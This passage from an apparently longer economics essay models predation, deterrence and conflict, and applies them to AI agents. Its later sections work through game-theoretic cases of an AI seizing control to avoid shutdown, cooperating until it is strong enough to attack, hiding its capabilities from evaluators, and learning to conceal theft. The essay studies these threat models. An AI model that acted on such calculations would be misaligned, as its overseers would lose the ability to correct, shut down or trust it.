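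A king can solve this by taxing everyone and protecting their property. In the model, conflict stops completely if property is valuable enough. But a king strong enough to protect property can also seize it. William the Conqueror declared all the land in England his own after 1066. When he needed money, he took back land he had granted, sold it, and sometimes took it from the buyer to resell at a higher price. In 1215, Magna Carta barred the king from levying taxes without the consent of a council of nobles.

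Boyce and Bruner's alternative is a social contract. The players commit their contributions first, then choose between producing and fighting. They contribute because they foresee that better protection will reduce fighting later. This works if production is valuable enough relative to the number of players, although property may remain partly insecure.

Their historical cases show why group size matters. In fifteenth-century Valencia, farmers along a canal took water in turn, so each had a reason to watch the one before, and a council of all the farmers judged anyone accused of wasting water. Early in the California Gold Rush, miners agreed on the size of claims at meetings and helped each other drive off intruders. After another 40,000 people arrived in 1849, more miners left protection to others, and the system collapsed.

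A platform that holds agents' bonds is in the king's position. If it keeps forfeited bonds, it gains 300 units from each false accusation, and an agent that expects to lose its bond anyway has no reason to behave. Paying forfeited bonds to the victims and letting an independent body decide disputes would remove most of the platform's temptation to make false accusations. It would also remove the platform's reason to pursue real offenders, so someone would have to pay it to do that.

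### Evidence from police and courts

Measuring deterrence is difficult because cities with more crime hire more police. A 1988 survey found that 18 of 22 studies showed either no relationship between police and crime or more crime where there were more police. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) looked for cases where the government had posted police for some reason other than the local crime rate.

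In July 1994, a bomb killed 85 people at the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires. A week later, the government put a 24-hour guard on Jewish and Muslim buildings. Di Tella and Schargrodsky compared car thefts from April to December on 876 blocks in three neighbourhoods, 37 of which contained guarded buildings. Monthly thefts per guarded block fell by 0.081, or 75 percent, relative to blocks more than two away, where the average was 0.108. Arrests can't easily explain the drop, since locking up thieves should have reduced theft on every block.

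The effect was very local. Blocks one or two away from a guard had no fewer thefts than the rest of the neighbourhood, except for a dip on adjacent blocks in the first month. Di Tella and Schargrodsky speculate that thieves needed time to learn that the guards stayed at their posts. If so, their perceived chance of capture deterred them. Guarding a block cost about $3,428 a month, while the thefts prevented there were worth about $680.

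Donohue, Ho and Leahy reanalysed the data in a chapter with the same main title, *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, and reached a different conclusion. They separated unguarded blocks within three blocks of a guard from those further away, and compared only blocks in the same neighbourhood with identical records of theft before the bombing. The guarded blocks did no better than the distant ones, but thefts on the nearby unguarded blocks rose by 0.06 a month. This suggests that the guards moved thieves to nearby blocks, as in the earlier example with two owners.

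The reanalysis has weaknesses too. It keeps only 21 guarded blocks, and most of them had no thefts before the bombing, so thefts there couldn't fall. Both results may also reflect parking bans near the guarded buildings and the transfer of police from other duties. Donohue and colleagues call the data inconclusive. The study remains decent evidence that thieves notice guards, but it doesn't show whether guards reduce theft overall.

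Other research gives firmer support for the idea that certainty of punishment deters crime. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) reviews about twenty years of economic studies and finds considerable evidence that more police or better lawful jobs reduce crime, but far less that harsher sentences do. Elsewhere, Chalfin and McCrary estimated that 10 percent more police reduces murders by about 6.7 percent, robberies by 5.6 percent and burglaries by 2.3 percent.

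An increase in police numbers may not raise the chance of detection by the same percentage, so these figures don't measure the effect of q itself. *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, by Anker, Doleac and Landersø, comes closer to measuring it. In 2005, Denmark began to add far more suspects to its DNA register, and the share of people charged with crimes who were registered rose from 4 percent to almost 40 percent within months. People charged just before and just after the change were otherwise similar. Registration reduced reoffending in the first year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42 percent.

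Registration also helps the police solve crimes, which could hide part of its deterrent effect. Anker and colleagues separated the two effects by looking at charges that police filed too soon after the crime for a DNA match to have played a part. They estimate that raising the chance of detection by 1 percent reduces crime by about 2.7 percent. The estimate comes from people who had already faced one charge and knew their DNA was on file, so it may not hold for thieves in general.

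The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Evidence from Finland complicates that view. The American Economic Association's *The effect of prison sentences on financial crime* (2026) summarises Huttunen and colleagues' study of 44,611 people accused of financial crimes. Courts there assign cases to judges at random, and some judges are much harsher than others. A prison sentence cut the chance of a new charge within three years by 43 percentage points. In fraud cases, it also cut the chance that the defendant's colleagues would commit a financial crime by 27 percentage points.

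The sentences averaged only 142 days and the effect on reoffending took two years to appear, so keeping people locked up doesn't explain it. Rehabilitation might, because Finnish prisons aim for it. The effect on colleagues looks more like deterrence, though seeing a co-worker go to prison may have taught them that fraudsters get caught as well as how severe the penalty is. The study compares prison with a milder penalty, so it doesn't show that making long sentences longer deters anyone. Its defendants were also older and better educated than most, and had more to lose.

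### When detection fails

A threshold of 27 percent is useful only to someone who knows q, and q depends on the thief. If a more capable agent halves its chance of detection from 20 to 10 percent, the fine needed to deter it rises from 300 to 700. At 1 percent, the fine must be 7,900. But capable agents may also earn more from work, which makes theft less attractive. With q at 10 percent and a fine of 200, theft stops paying once the agent earns 3.5 per unit of work. The net effect depends on whether the agent's ability to hide improves faster than its ability to earn.

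Heavier penalties can make detection harder. Suppose q is 10 percent, and the agent can halve it by putting another 20 units of effort into hiding the theft. With a fine of 200, the agent gains 50 from a careless theft and 45 from a hidden one, so it doesn't bother to hide. With a fine of 500, those gains become 20 and 30, so it hides. The agent gains less under the higher fine but still profits from stealing, and the enforcer now detects only half as many thefts. Becker saw the same incentive in rich offenders, who have more to lose from prison than poor ones and so spend more on planning, lawyers and even bribes.

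Training can create this incentive without any fine. A developer that penalises every theft it notices makes careless theft less rewarding, but leaves the reward for unnoticed theft unchanged. If hidden theft brings more reward than honest work, training may make the agent better at hiding.

The enforcer may then see fewer thefts and conclude that the penalty is working. An owner can check this by having a trusted tester take small amounts of computing time and counting how many of these thefts the monitors report. If they report 8 out of 40, q is about 20 percent for a thief as skilled as the tester, and probably lower for a better one.

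## Adding the future: when patience restrains taking and when it encourages it

So far the agent has weighed one theft against one period of work. If it will still be around afterwards, it must also consider how the theft will affect its later income. How much that matters to it now depends partly on its discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to next period's gains. If δ is 0.9, 100 units next period are worth 90 now, and 100 units the period after that are worth 81. An income of 1 unit every period for ever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 units when δ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99.

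In some economists' models, patience leads an agent to take less so that its victims keep producing, while in others it makes the agent more willing to fight, because a single win ends the conflict for good.

### Bandits who settle down

In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China, taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for using his army against bandits, and he defeated the large band led by White Wolf. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) reports that most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits. This seems odd at first, because the warlord robbed the same people year after year, while bandits soon moved on.

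Olson argues that a roving bandit has little reason to leave anything behind. People who expect to lose everything produce very little, so there is soon little to steal. A stationary bandit, who plans to stay and keeps other thieves out, collects more by taking a regular share and letting people keep the rest.

Suppose farmers harvest 100 sacks of grain if nobody taxes them, and one sack less for each percentage point of tax. A 50 percent tax brings the ruler half of 50 sacks, or 25. An 80 percent tax brings him only 16, because the harvest falls to 20. A ruler who cares only about revenue therefore sets the tax at 50 percent. He also has a reason to pay for irrigation, because he receives half of any increase in the harvest. He keeps spending until one more sack spent would add only two to the harvest, since his share would then just cover what he spent. Olson calls this kind of stake an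 "encompassing interest".

Olson dislikes calling such rulers "predatory" and compares them to a rancher who waters and protects his cattle. These rulers are still predators in the sense used here, because the farmers don't consent, but the farmers eat better than they would under White Wolf.

The ruler holds back only if he expects to stay in power. If he cares only about the coming year, he gains by confiscating anything worth more than a year's tax on it. A mill worth 100 that yields 10 a year in tax is safe from a ruler who expects to collect for decades, but not from one who expects to lose power next spring. Olson thinks this is why subjects had good reason to wish their king a long life, and why hereditary succession could benefit them even though a king's son was almost never the most talented candidate.

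In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that this argument treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. The objection leaves the arithmetic intact, but it does limit where we can use it. A ruler restrains himself for the sake of later revenue only if revenue is what he wants. (Armed groups in eastern Congo, which taxed some villages and looted others, provide a better test than a few famous dictators.)

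### Thompson's four games

Thompson applies this reasoning to the superintelligent AI that wants zinc and gives no weight to human welfare. He sets up four games, weakening the humans' position each time.

**Sanctions.** The AI chooses whether to buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, the humans choose whether to take the zinc back and punish the AI, for instance by limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access. Thompson assumes that the punishment would hurt the AI enough to make buying the better choice, so the outcome depends on whether the threat is credible. If punishing the AI would leave the humans worse off than accepting the theft, the AI steals.

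The prospect of future losses can make such a threat credible, especially when the victim is patient. The owner who dropped a case that would have cost 30 units, because the thief had nothing left to recover, should pursue it after all if that prevents the loss of another 100 units next period and the owner's δ is above 0.3.

**Rival AIs.** Now the AI can evade or undo any punishment, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas, and the humans can move part of their zinc production to a rival's area. The AI can take everything, or it can skim, which means taking little enough that the humans prefer to stay. If it ever takes everything, they leave for good and its later income falls, so a patient AI skims.

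The humans' threat to leave works only if the rival would treat them better. Thompson assumes it would, perhaps because it needs less zinc. If every AI wanted zinc equally badly and took everything from newcomers, moving would achieve nothing. People can also move more easily than mines and power stations can.

**A single dominant AI.** Here the humans can neither punish the AI nor leave. The AI can take everything once, or tax them lightly enough that they have a reason to keep producing. Let S be the gain from taking everything once, T the tax per period, and s what the AI can still take in each period after it has taken everything.

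Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stripping the humans is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging shows that the AI prefers to tax when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left-hand side is the discounted fall in what the AI could take next period if it strips now, and the right-hand side is what it gives up now by taxing instead. With S = 100, T = 30 and s = 5, δ must be at least 70/95, about 0.74, for the AI to tax. If δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and stripping 145, so it taxes. If δ is 0.5, the values are 60 and 105, so it strips.

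The same condition applies to skimming when there are rivals. In both games, Thompson assumes the AI would earn less from trade than from any form of taking, so it never trades.

**Trade on credit.** In the last game, the AI can take only once, so it has no later income to protect. The humans move first, and they produce only enough zinc for themselves because the AI would take all of a larger stock. The AI then decides whether to raid that small stock, ignore the humans, or pay in advance for zinc they will produce later.

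Suppose the raid is worth 5 to the AI, ignoring the humans is worth 15 because the AI can use its effort elsewhere, and buying zinc is worth 20. The zinc arrives later, so its value now is 20δ. The AI pays in advance if δ is at least 0.75. Thompson takes the idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in west central Africa in the late precolonial period. People there could not defend their goods, but nobody could steal goods that did not exist yet.

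The game's weakness is that it ends when the humans deliver the zinc. An AI strong enough to take anything could then take back its payment, unless the humans had already used it up. Humans who expected this would accept payment only in things like food or medical care.

### How much protection this gives

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if humans can't impose credible punishments, humans have nowhere to go, and the AI is impatient. He expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can restore itself from a backup.

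A long-lived agent can still be impatient. An agent trained to finish a task by Friday may care about nothing after Friday, however long its files survive. An agent may also doubt that it will keep its position. If its δ is 0.99 but it has a 30 percent chance each period of losing control of the humans, it values the next period's takings at 0.99 × 0.7, or about 0.69, of today's. That is below 0.74, so it strips them, as Olson's insecure ruler does.

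Even a patient AI might want to promise restraint so that humans invest more. Thompson suggests it could accept a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share. Suppose a promise never to take more than 20 percent persuaded the humans to raise production from 100 to 200. The AI's tax would rise from 30 to 40, but there would then be 200 to seize, so δ would have to be at least 0.82 for it to keep the promise. Olson points out that nobody can enforce an autocrat's promises, because an autocrat by definition can overrule every judge.

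Thompson's results limit how much an AI would destroy, but they don't show that the people it preserved would have decent lives. He treats slavery as a version of the taxation game, in which a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education only as far as they raised output.

### When the AI can do without its victims

The argument for taxing depends heavily on s, which is low because production collapses once the humans have lost everything. If the AI also seizes the mines and machines and can run them itself to earn 40 a period, s is 40, while taxing would bring only 30. The condition becomes 60δ ≥ 70, which no δ below 1 can satisfy. Stripping brings more in the first period and in every later one, so no amount of patience would restrain the AI.

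Thompson replies in a footnote that a superintelligent AI may have better things to do than mine zinc, such as designing spacecraft, and could therefore gain by leaving the mining to humans. If running the mines took effort that would have earned 15 elsewhere, the AI would gain only 25 a period from them. Taxing would then be better if δ is at least 0.93. The reply weakens as additional AI workers become cheaper to make, because the AI gives up less other work to run the mines.

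He also argues that a self-sufficient AI that is indifferent to what humans own would have little reason to steal, and that humans might pay it to limit any damage it causes as a side effect. But a self-sufficient AI may not be indifferent, since it could run every mine and factory without human workers and still want the land and electricity that people use.

In this example, patience can even make the AI more likely to seize the mines. Suppose it has to spend the whole haul on getting the mines running, so it gains nothing in the first period and 40 in each later one. Seizing is then worth 40δ/(1 − δ), and taxing is still worth 30/(1 − δ). The AI seizes the mines if δ is above 0.75 and taxes them if δ is below that.

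### Winning once to stop arming

Garfinkel and Skaperdas find a similar reversal between two equal rivals. Suppose the two agents both claim a block of idle computing time worth 100 units, and another such block will be available next period. In each period they arm, then either fight or divide the block. Fighting destroys 10 percent of the current block and 10 percent of the next one.

If they settle, each gets what it would have expected from fighting plus half of what fighting would have destroyed. Arms still improve a side's terms, so each spends 22.5 units on them when m = 1. They divide the block equally, so each ends the period with 50 − 22.5 = 27.5 units.

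If there were only one period, they would settle. Each has already paid for its arms, and half of the whole block is worth 50, while an even chance of winning the damaged block is worth 45. But a fight in the first period eliminates the loser, so the winner takes the whole of the next block without having to arm. Leaving out the arms that both have already bought, the choice is between

- 45 + 45δ from fighting, and
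- 50 + 27.5δ from settling.

Fighting is better if δ is above about 0.29, because a patient agent values the chance of never having to arm again more than the 5 units it would lose now by fighting. An impatient agent settles because it cares mainly about those 5 units.

Other numbers make peace more likely. If fighting destroyed 20 percent of both blocks, the agents would settle at any δ below 1. If it destroyed 10 percent but m were 0.5, they would fight only if δ were above 0.8, because they would spend less on arms under a settlement and so have less to save by fighting.

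Many social scientists instead expect patience to support cooperation, following Robert Axelrod's work in the 1980s. In the repeated games he studied, an agent that cheats today faces a partner who can retaliate tomorrow. Garfinkel and Skaperdas get a different result because in their model the loser of a fight doesn't come back. If the loser survived and could rearm, the winner would save less on future arms and the case for fighting would be weaker.

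Trade gives countries another reason not to fight. *International Trade and Stable Resolutions of Resource Disputes* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2023) studies two countries that can trade with each other only if they stay at peace. When war is destructive enough, peace is stable even without gains from trade. When war is only moderately destructive, peace can still be stable if the countries produce sufficiently different goods, because trade is then worth more to them.

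If two countries' goods are too similar, armed peace between them may last only when one has far more resources than the other. Evenly matched countries arm more heavily, so each would save more on arms by removing its rival. If this carries over to AI, the most dangerous time could be when AI systems and humans control similar amounts of resources.

### Fighting to avoid shutdown

An AI may also fight to avoid being switched off. Denis Saklakov models this choice in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. The AI earns 1 unit of reward in each period that it runs. While humans remain in control, they switch it off with probability h in each period. The AI can instead seize control immediately, losing K units of reward once. It earns nothing in that period, but nobody can switch it off afterwards.

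If an AI earns a reward of 1 per period and humans switch it off with probability h each period, staying under human control is worth 1/(1 − δ(1 − h)), where δ is the AI's discount factor. Taking over is worth δ/(1 − δ) − K, where K is the loss from carrying out the takeover, measured in periods of reward. With δ at 0.99 and h at 1 percent, staying is worth about 50 and taking over is worth 99 − K, so the AI gains by taking over if K is less than about 49.

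The table gives three of Saklakov's cases and, in the second row, one with a much smaller chance of shutdown.

| δ | Chance of shutdown per period | Value of staying | Value of a free takeover | Most the AI would pay to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.3 | 99 | 48.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 91.0 | 99 | 8.0 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.3 | 9 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.3 | 1 | Nothing |

The AI in this model gains no resources by taking over. It still earns 1 unit a period, and the only benefit is that nobody can stop it. If humans never switched it off, it would have no reason to take over. Human suspicion can therefore increase the danger. If nervous operators raise the chance of shutdown from 0.1 to 1 percent, the AI will give up about six times as much to be rid of them.

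Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds. If a takeover can fail and leave the AI with nothing, the AI in the first row must choose between a certain 50.3 and a chance of 99. Takeover is then the better choice only if its chance of success is above about 51 percent, even when the attempt itself uses up nothing. If the attempt uses up 20 units whether or not it works, the chance must be above 71 percent.

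A more patient AI would accept much worse odds. With δ at 0.999 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown each period, staying is worth about 91 and a successful takeover is worth 999, so a 10 percent chance of success is enough to make a takeover attempt worthwhile. As δ approaches 1, the value of permanent control grows without limit, but the value of staying never exceeds 100 because humans will switch the AI off after 100 periods on average.

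That result depends on the strong assumption that control is permanent. Rival AIs might attack the new ruler, or its machines might fail without people to repair them. If the AI in the first row also had a 1 percent chance per period of losing everything after a takeover, a free and certain takeover would be worth only 49.7, and the AI would do slightly better by staying.

Saklakov also keeps the AI's abilities fixed, so a takeover that is ever worthwhile is worthwhile immediately. An AI that is growing stronger may prefer to wait. Suppose an attempt uses up no resources and has a 40 percent chance of success now, but will have a 90 percent chance in ten periods. Attacking now is worth about 40, never attacking about 50, and waiting to attack about 82. The AI therefore cooperates for ten periods and then attacks, so its operators can infer little about what it will do later from its good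 behaviour in the meantime.

### Deals that cannot last

Humans and AI could both avoid the losses from a fight by making a deal. Suppose two sides dispute 100 units, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20. Each expects 40 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 40. Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, which makes it hard to explain why rational states ever fight.

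Fearon found essentially two answers. Each side may know more about its own strength or resolve than the other does, and has a reason to exaggerate it. Or there may be a commitment problem, like the one Grossman's two states solved by fortifying their border. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* mentions Fearon's third possibility, a prize the sides can't divide, but notes that they could still draw lots for it.

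Commitment problems are especially severe when one side is growing stronger. Suppose humans and an AI dispute 100 units in each of two periods. Humans would have a 90 percent chance of winning a war now but only a 10 percent chance next period. War destroys 20 percent of what is at stake, and whoever wins now keeps the prize in both periods.

If humans fight now, they can expect 72 in each period, or 72 + 72δ in total. If they keep the peace, the AI might let them have all 100 units now. But next period it could expect 72 from a war, so it won't accept less, and humans can get at most 28. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 + 28δ to them, and they do better to attack now if their δ is above 0.64.

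If both sides have a δ close to 1, humans expect about 144 from the war and the AI about 16. Yet both would prefer a deal that gave humans 160 over the two periods and the AI 40. The obstacle is that the AI will gain by demanding more than its promised share once it is stronger. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) credits the political scientist Robert Powell with the point that commitment problems can cause war even when both sides have perfect information.

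Goldstein argues that such problems are unusually likely between humans and AI. AI systems become more capable as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may begin to improve themselves. Sudden gains are the most dangerous, because gradual ones allow repeated bargains. In the example, if the humans' chance of winning fell only from 90 to 80 percent, the AI could always offer them enough to make peace better than fighting.

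Some deals that humans and AI might want to make would change which side is stronger. An AI that accepts an off-switch gives up power, and so do humans who allow it to improve itself. A partial concession on either also shifts power, so there is no obvious compromise. Goldstein adds that once a war has begun, the sides may lack shared stopping points. Human enemies have sometimes agreed, without saying so, to stop at a coastline or spare each other's cities. An AI may have no cities or territory, which would make such mutual restraint harder.

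His argument also covers Fearon's problem of private information. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's test score into its chance of winning a war, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Many humans may also be sure they would win and so see no reason to bargain.

These are good reasons to expect bargaining to be difficult. It is harder to say how often it would fail, because Goldstein is comparing human wars with a kind of conflict that has never happened, and most of those wars had some of the same problems. He also restricts the argument to AI with roughly human-level power. A system far stronger than people would have little to lose in a fight and little reason to bargain.

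Humans can respond to a coming shift in power by stopping it. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), humans halt the development of a more capable AI when they expect the later deal to leave them worse off than the present one. Both sides can then lose the benefits of a better AI. If the AI could commit now to a later deal, humans would halt development only when no such deal could leave both sides at least as well off as stopping.

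A capable AI may also hide its abilities to avoid being halted. If continuing is worth 50 units to it and evaluators catch 40 percent of systems that hide, hiding is worthwhile as long as its drawbacks amount to less than 30 units. The same is true of a well-intentioned AI that values continuing, so in this model concealment is not evidence of bad intentions.

Software might be able to make binding promises that a king could not, perhaps by letting others inspect or limit it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls commitment a natural solution to the lack of trust in AI agents, which can deceive others and which their owners can easily create or delete. It also warns that agents might race to make incompatible commitments. Two agents that have each irrevocably promised to take 60 of the same 100 units will fight. Mohseni adds that any binding arrangement must hold an AI that may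 later be able to outwit its enforcers, and that it is most likely to work if people make it while they still have leverage.

### The facts that decide

A very patient agent gives little weight to a single gain or cost, because incomes that last for many periods are worth so much more. Let y be its income per period if it carries on as it is, and h the chance per period that this income ends. After a successful takeover, its income is z and the chance of losing it is g. If the takeover succeeds with probability π and failure leaves nothing, the agent attacks when

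π × z/g > y/h.

Here 1/h and 1/g are the average number of periods each income lasts. In Thompson's taxation game, z is small because the humans stop producing. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, z is large because the winner no longer needs arms. Saklakov sets g to zero. These assumptions explain why patience has opposite effects in their models.

The next table applies the rule to the agent that earns 100 units of computing time a period by working and has a 60 percent chance of seizing the other owner's machines.

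| Income after seizure | Chance of losing it per period | Chance of shutdown while working | Value of seizing | Value of working | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 1% | 6,000 | 10,000 | Works |
| 200 | 0.2% | 1% | 60,000 | 10,000 | Seizes |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1% | 3,000 | 10,000 | Works |
| 200 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 60,000 | 100,000 | Works |

In the second row, the agent attacks because it could hold the machines for 500 periods on average. In the third row, the machines are nearly useless without the owner's staff, who leave. In the last row, the agent's position at work is secure enough that it has too much to lose.

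An analyst therefore needs to find out whether the agent could use what it took without its victims' help, how long it could keep what it took, and how safe it would be if it took nothing. A thief that runs jobs on someone else's machines usually keeps the machines only until the owner notices. If the owner has a 20 percent chance of noticing in each period, the seizure in the first row is worth 600 instead of 6,000.

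An impatient agent gives more weight to immediate gains. With δ at 0.5, the AI in Saklakov's model doesn't take over even when it faces a 50% chance of shutdown, but the AI in Thompson's taxation game takes everything the humans have. Developers who train agents to ignore the distant future may therefore get fewer attempts at takeover and more ordinary theft.

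## Comparing taking with trade

The AI agent in the running example could offer the owner a deal. Suppose 40 of the owner's 100 units of computing time sit nearly idle at night and are worth 8 to the owner. The agent offers 20 units of work for them. It then ends up with 80 + 40 = 120, compared with 100 from its usual paid work, and the owner gains 12. The agent would still rather steal against a guard of 25 units, since stealing then left it with 125 on average, but it would trade against a guard of 100, since stealing then gained it nothing.

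A side that could lose a fight can rely on trade for safety only if it can keep offering the stronger side more than taking would bring. It isn't enough that both sides gain from the trade.

### A market where taking always wins

The economist Tyler Cowen once complained that people worried about AI had never produced a formal model of the danger. *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* responds with a model of a textbook market. Each consumer starts with some of every good, and they trade at prices that balance supply and demand. One consumer is a superintelligent AI that can kill all the others and take their goods before trading opens. Doing so uses up nothing and can't fail.

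The AI never does better by sparing people, because after killing everyone it owns every good that exists, and no trade could give it more. Sparing people is equally good only if the AI would get everything it wants anyway. The author admits that adding the option to kill everyone feels "almost like cheating" and that the model doesn't cover whether a real AI could do it.

The result depends on leaving out production and losses from fighting. Nobody in this market makes anything, so the AI loses no future goods by killing the people who would have made them. One reader asked for a version in which people produce, which could change the answer. Suppose seizing everything would bring the AI 100 units at once, and fighting would use up 20. If people would otherwise keep producing goods, and buying them would bring the AI a net gain of 5 units each period, trade is worth 5/(1 − δ). That is more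 than the 80 from seizure if δ is above about 0.94. If people had nothing to sell, the AI would gain from seizure unless fighting used up all 100 units.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

People may have something to sell even to an AI that does everything better. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer hires the accountant because she could bill $500 in the time the return would take her. The accountant has a comparative advantage, which means that the return takes the accountant away from less valuable work than it would the lawyer.

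Suppose an AI can design 100 parts or repair 10 machines in an hour, while a person can design one part or repair one machine. The AI gives up 10 designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the AI gives the person 4 designs for each repair, the AI gains 6 designs and the person gains 3. Both gain at any rate between 1 and 10 designs per repair.

This doesn't guarantee the person a living. Suppose hardware is plentiful, so anyone can run the AI for another hour on 5 units of energy. A repair by the AI then uses half a unit, so nobody will pay a person more than that for one. The person still earns more from repairs than from designs, which now sell for a twentieth of a unit each. But if feeding and housing a person takes 2 units of energy per hour of work, the wage is too low to live on.

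The economics writer Noah Smith argues that most people could keep well-paid jobs because the total amount of AI is limited. Mohseni notes that Smith makes an exception if energy can be turned into computing, because starving people to run more AI could then be profitable. Salib and Goldstein accept the exception, but they think a very capable AI might end the energy shortage, for instance by helping to build fusion reactors. AI would then be limited by something people don't need to survive, such as chips. That is possible, but Mohseni points out that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

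Comparative advantage doesn't prevent seizure either. If the AI trades 4 designs for each repair, it gains 6 designs per repair. If it could force the person to work for 1 design per repair, it would gain 9. It prefers to trade only if forcing the person would use up more than 3 designs per repair.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A company loses money when its AI spends resources on goals the company doesn't share, so the company has good reason to switch the AI off or retrain it. If the AI resists, the state will back the company. An AI that expects this has a reason to act first. In their game, humans and the AI each choose either to ignore the other side or to attack it, which means trying to disempower it permanently.

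| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore the AI | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does: 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other stays peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have had 3,000 in peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It depends only on how the payoffs rank, and that ranking rests on the assumption that attackers have the advantage over defenders.

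Threatening the AI with punishment does little to deter it, because it already expects to be switched off. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a legal right not to be switched off would help by itself. Such a right benefits the AI only by making humans worse off, so the AI would expect humans to withdraw it later. A contract not to attack would fail as well, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

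One proposal is to give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. An AI could then sell a vaccine design for computing time and go to court if the buyer didn't pay. It would need property rights so that nobody could confiscate the computing time, and the right to sue for harm so that customers couldn't bargain by threatening to destroy the AI. Each contract would be small enough for a court to enforce.

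In the model, every completed trade is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends trade for good. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

That total leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more trades are needed, but this is true only for a patient agent. Trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is above 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At a δ of 0.99, trade is worth at most 300, however long it continues. Frequent trades make this requirement easier to meet. With one trade a day, a δ of 0.9994 means that gains a year away count for about 80 percent of today's.

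Even when trade is worth more than attack, the outcome can be peaceful or violent, because each side still does better to attack if it expects the other to attack. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* finds the same two outcomes when the AI has no incentive to confront humans who trust it. In Salib and Goldstein's game, if lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to trade. If lasting trade is worth 10,000, 17 percent is enough. Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting AIs rights would also help by showing them that humans intend to trade.

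### Whether rights would make AI more dangerous

An AI that can own property can also buy weapons, or more computing power to improve itself. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs keep their rights only if they don't use their wealth to become more capable of harming people. They also argue that what matters is whether an AI would gain more by attacking than by trading, rather than whether it could win.

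*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that giving AIs rights need not make it illegal to switch off a dangerous one, because courts already balance one person's rights against another's and could do the same between people and AI systems. It also argues that an off-switch would be at least as safe and feasible under such a system as when the law treats AIs as mere objects. A rule that allowed shutdown only on evidence of danger could also make well-behaved AIs less inclined to rebel, since in the earlier takeover model, an AI facing a lower chance of shutdown would give up much less to take over. But the rule would have to allow shutdown quickly enough to stop an AI that was already attacking.

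Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AIs of moderate power, a wide range around human level. They accept that the most capable systems "may simply not need anything from humans" and may face no risk in attacking them. They think an AI would have to be extraordinarily strong to reach that point. It would need to win with little effort or loss, with almost no chance of defeat, and so quickly that people couldn't destroy their own resources to spite it. It would also need so much time, energy and computing power that it gained nothing by handing work to people.

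That last requirement seems too strict. An AI may save something by hiring people and still gain more by using their land and energy for its own projects. Trade is better for the AI only if the saving exceeds what those projects lose to people's upkeep.

### Barnett's case for freedom

Matthew Barnett made a broader case in 2024 for granting AIs freedom. He imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants only paperclips. If it steals, it risks being shut down and making no more paperclips. If the law lets it own property, it can buy or make paperclips openly instead. Barnett accepts that the argument fails for an AI that values stealing for its own sake, but he expects few AIs to be like that.

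One reply is that the AI would get more paperclips by both owning property and committing profitable crimes. Suppose an AI with 100 units could double its wealth through a crime, with a 40 percent chance of getting caught and losing everything. It expects to end up with 120, so it commits the crime. Like the bonds discussed earlier, property gives the AI something to lose, but here it deters the crime only if the chance of getting caught is above 50 percent.

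Barnett also relies on Fearon's point that there is usually a deal both sides prefer to war, but such a deal can amount to extortion. If people were certain to lose a war with the AI, and the war would destroy 1 percent of all resources, the AI would expect to get 99 percent by fighting. A deal that gave the AI 99.5 percent and people half a percent would then be better for both sides than war, even though people would have lost almost everything.

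### A social contract with AI

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues for giving AIs rights because attempts to control them fail. An AI that expects its developers to delete or retrain it if its values differ from theirs has a reason to hide those values. The more capable it becomes, the better it hides them, until people can no longer tell whether it is cooperating. She therefore proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" with two basic rights. Deleting a qualifying AI would be a crime, and the AI would own its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves) and the computing power it needs to exist. In return, AIs would pay taxes and answer for their actions in court. People would extend these rights gradually, as each side earned the other's trust.

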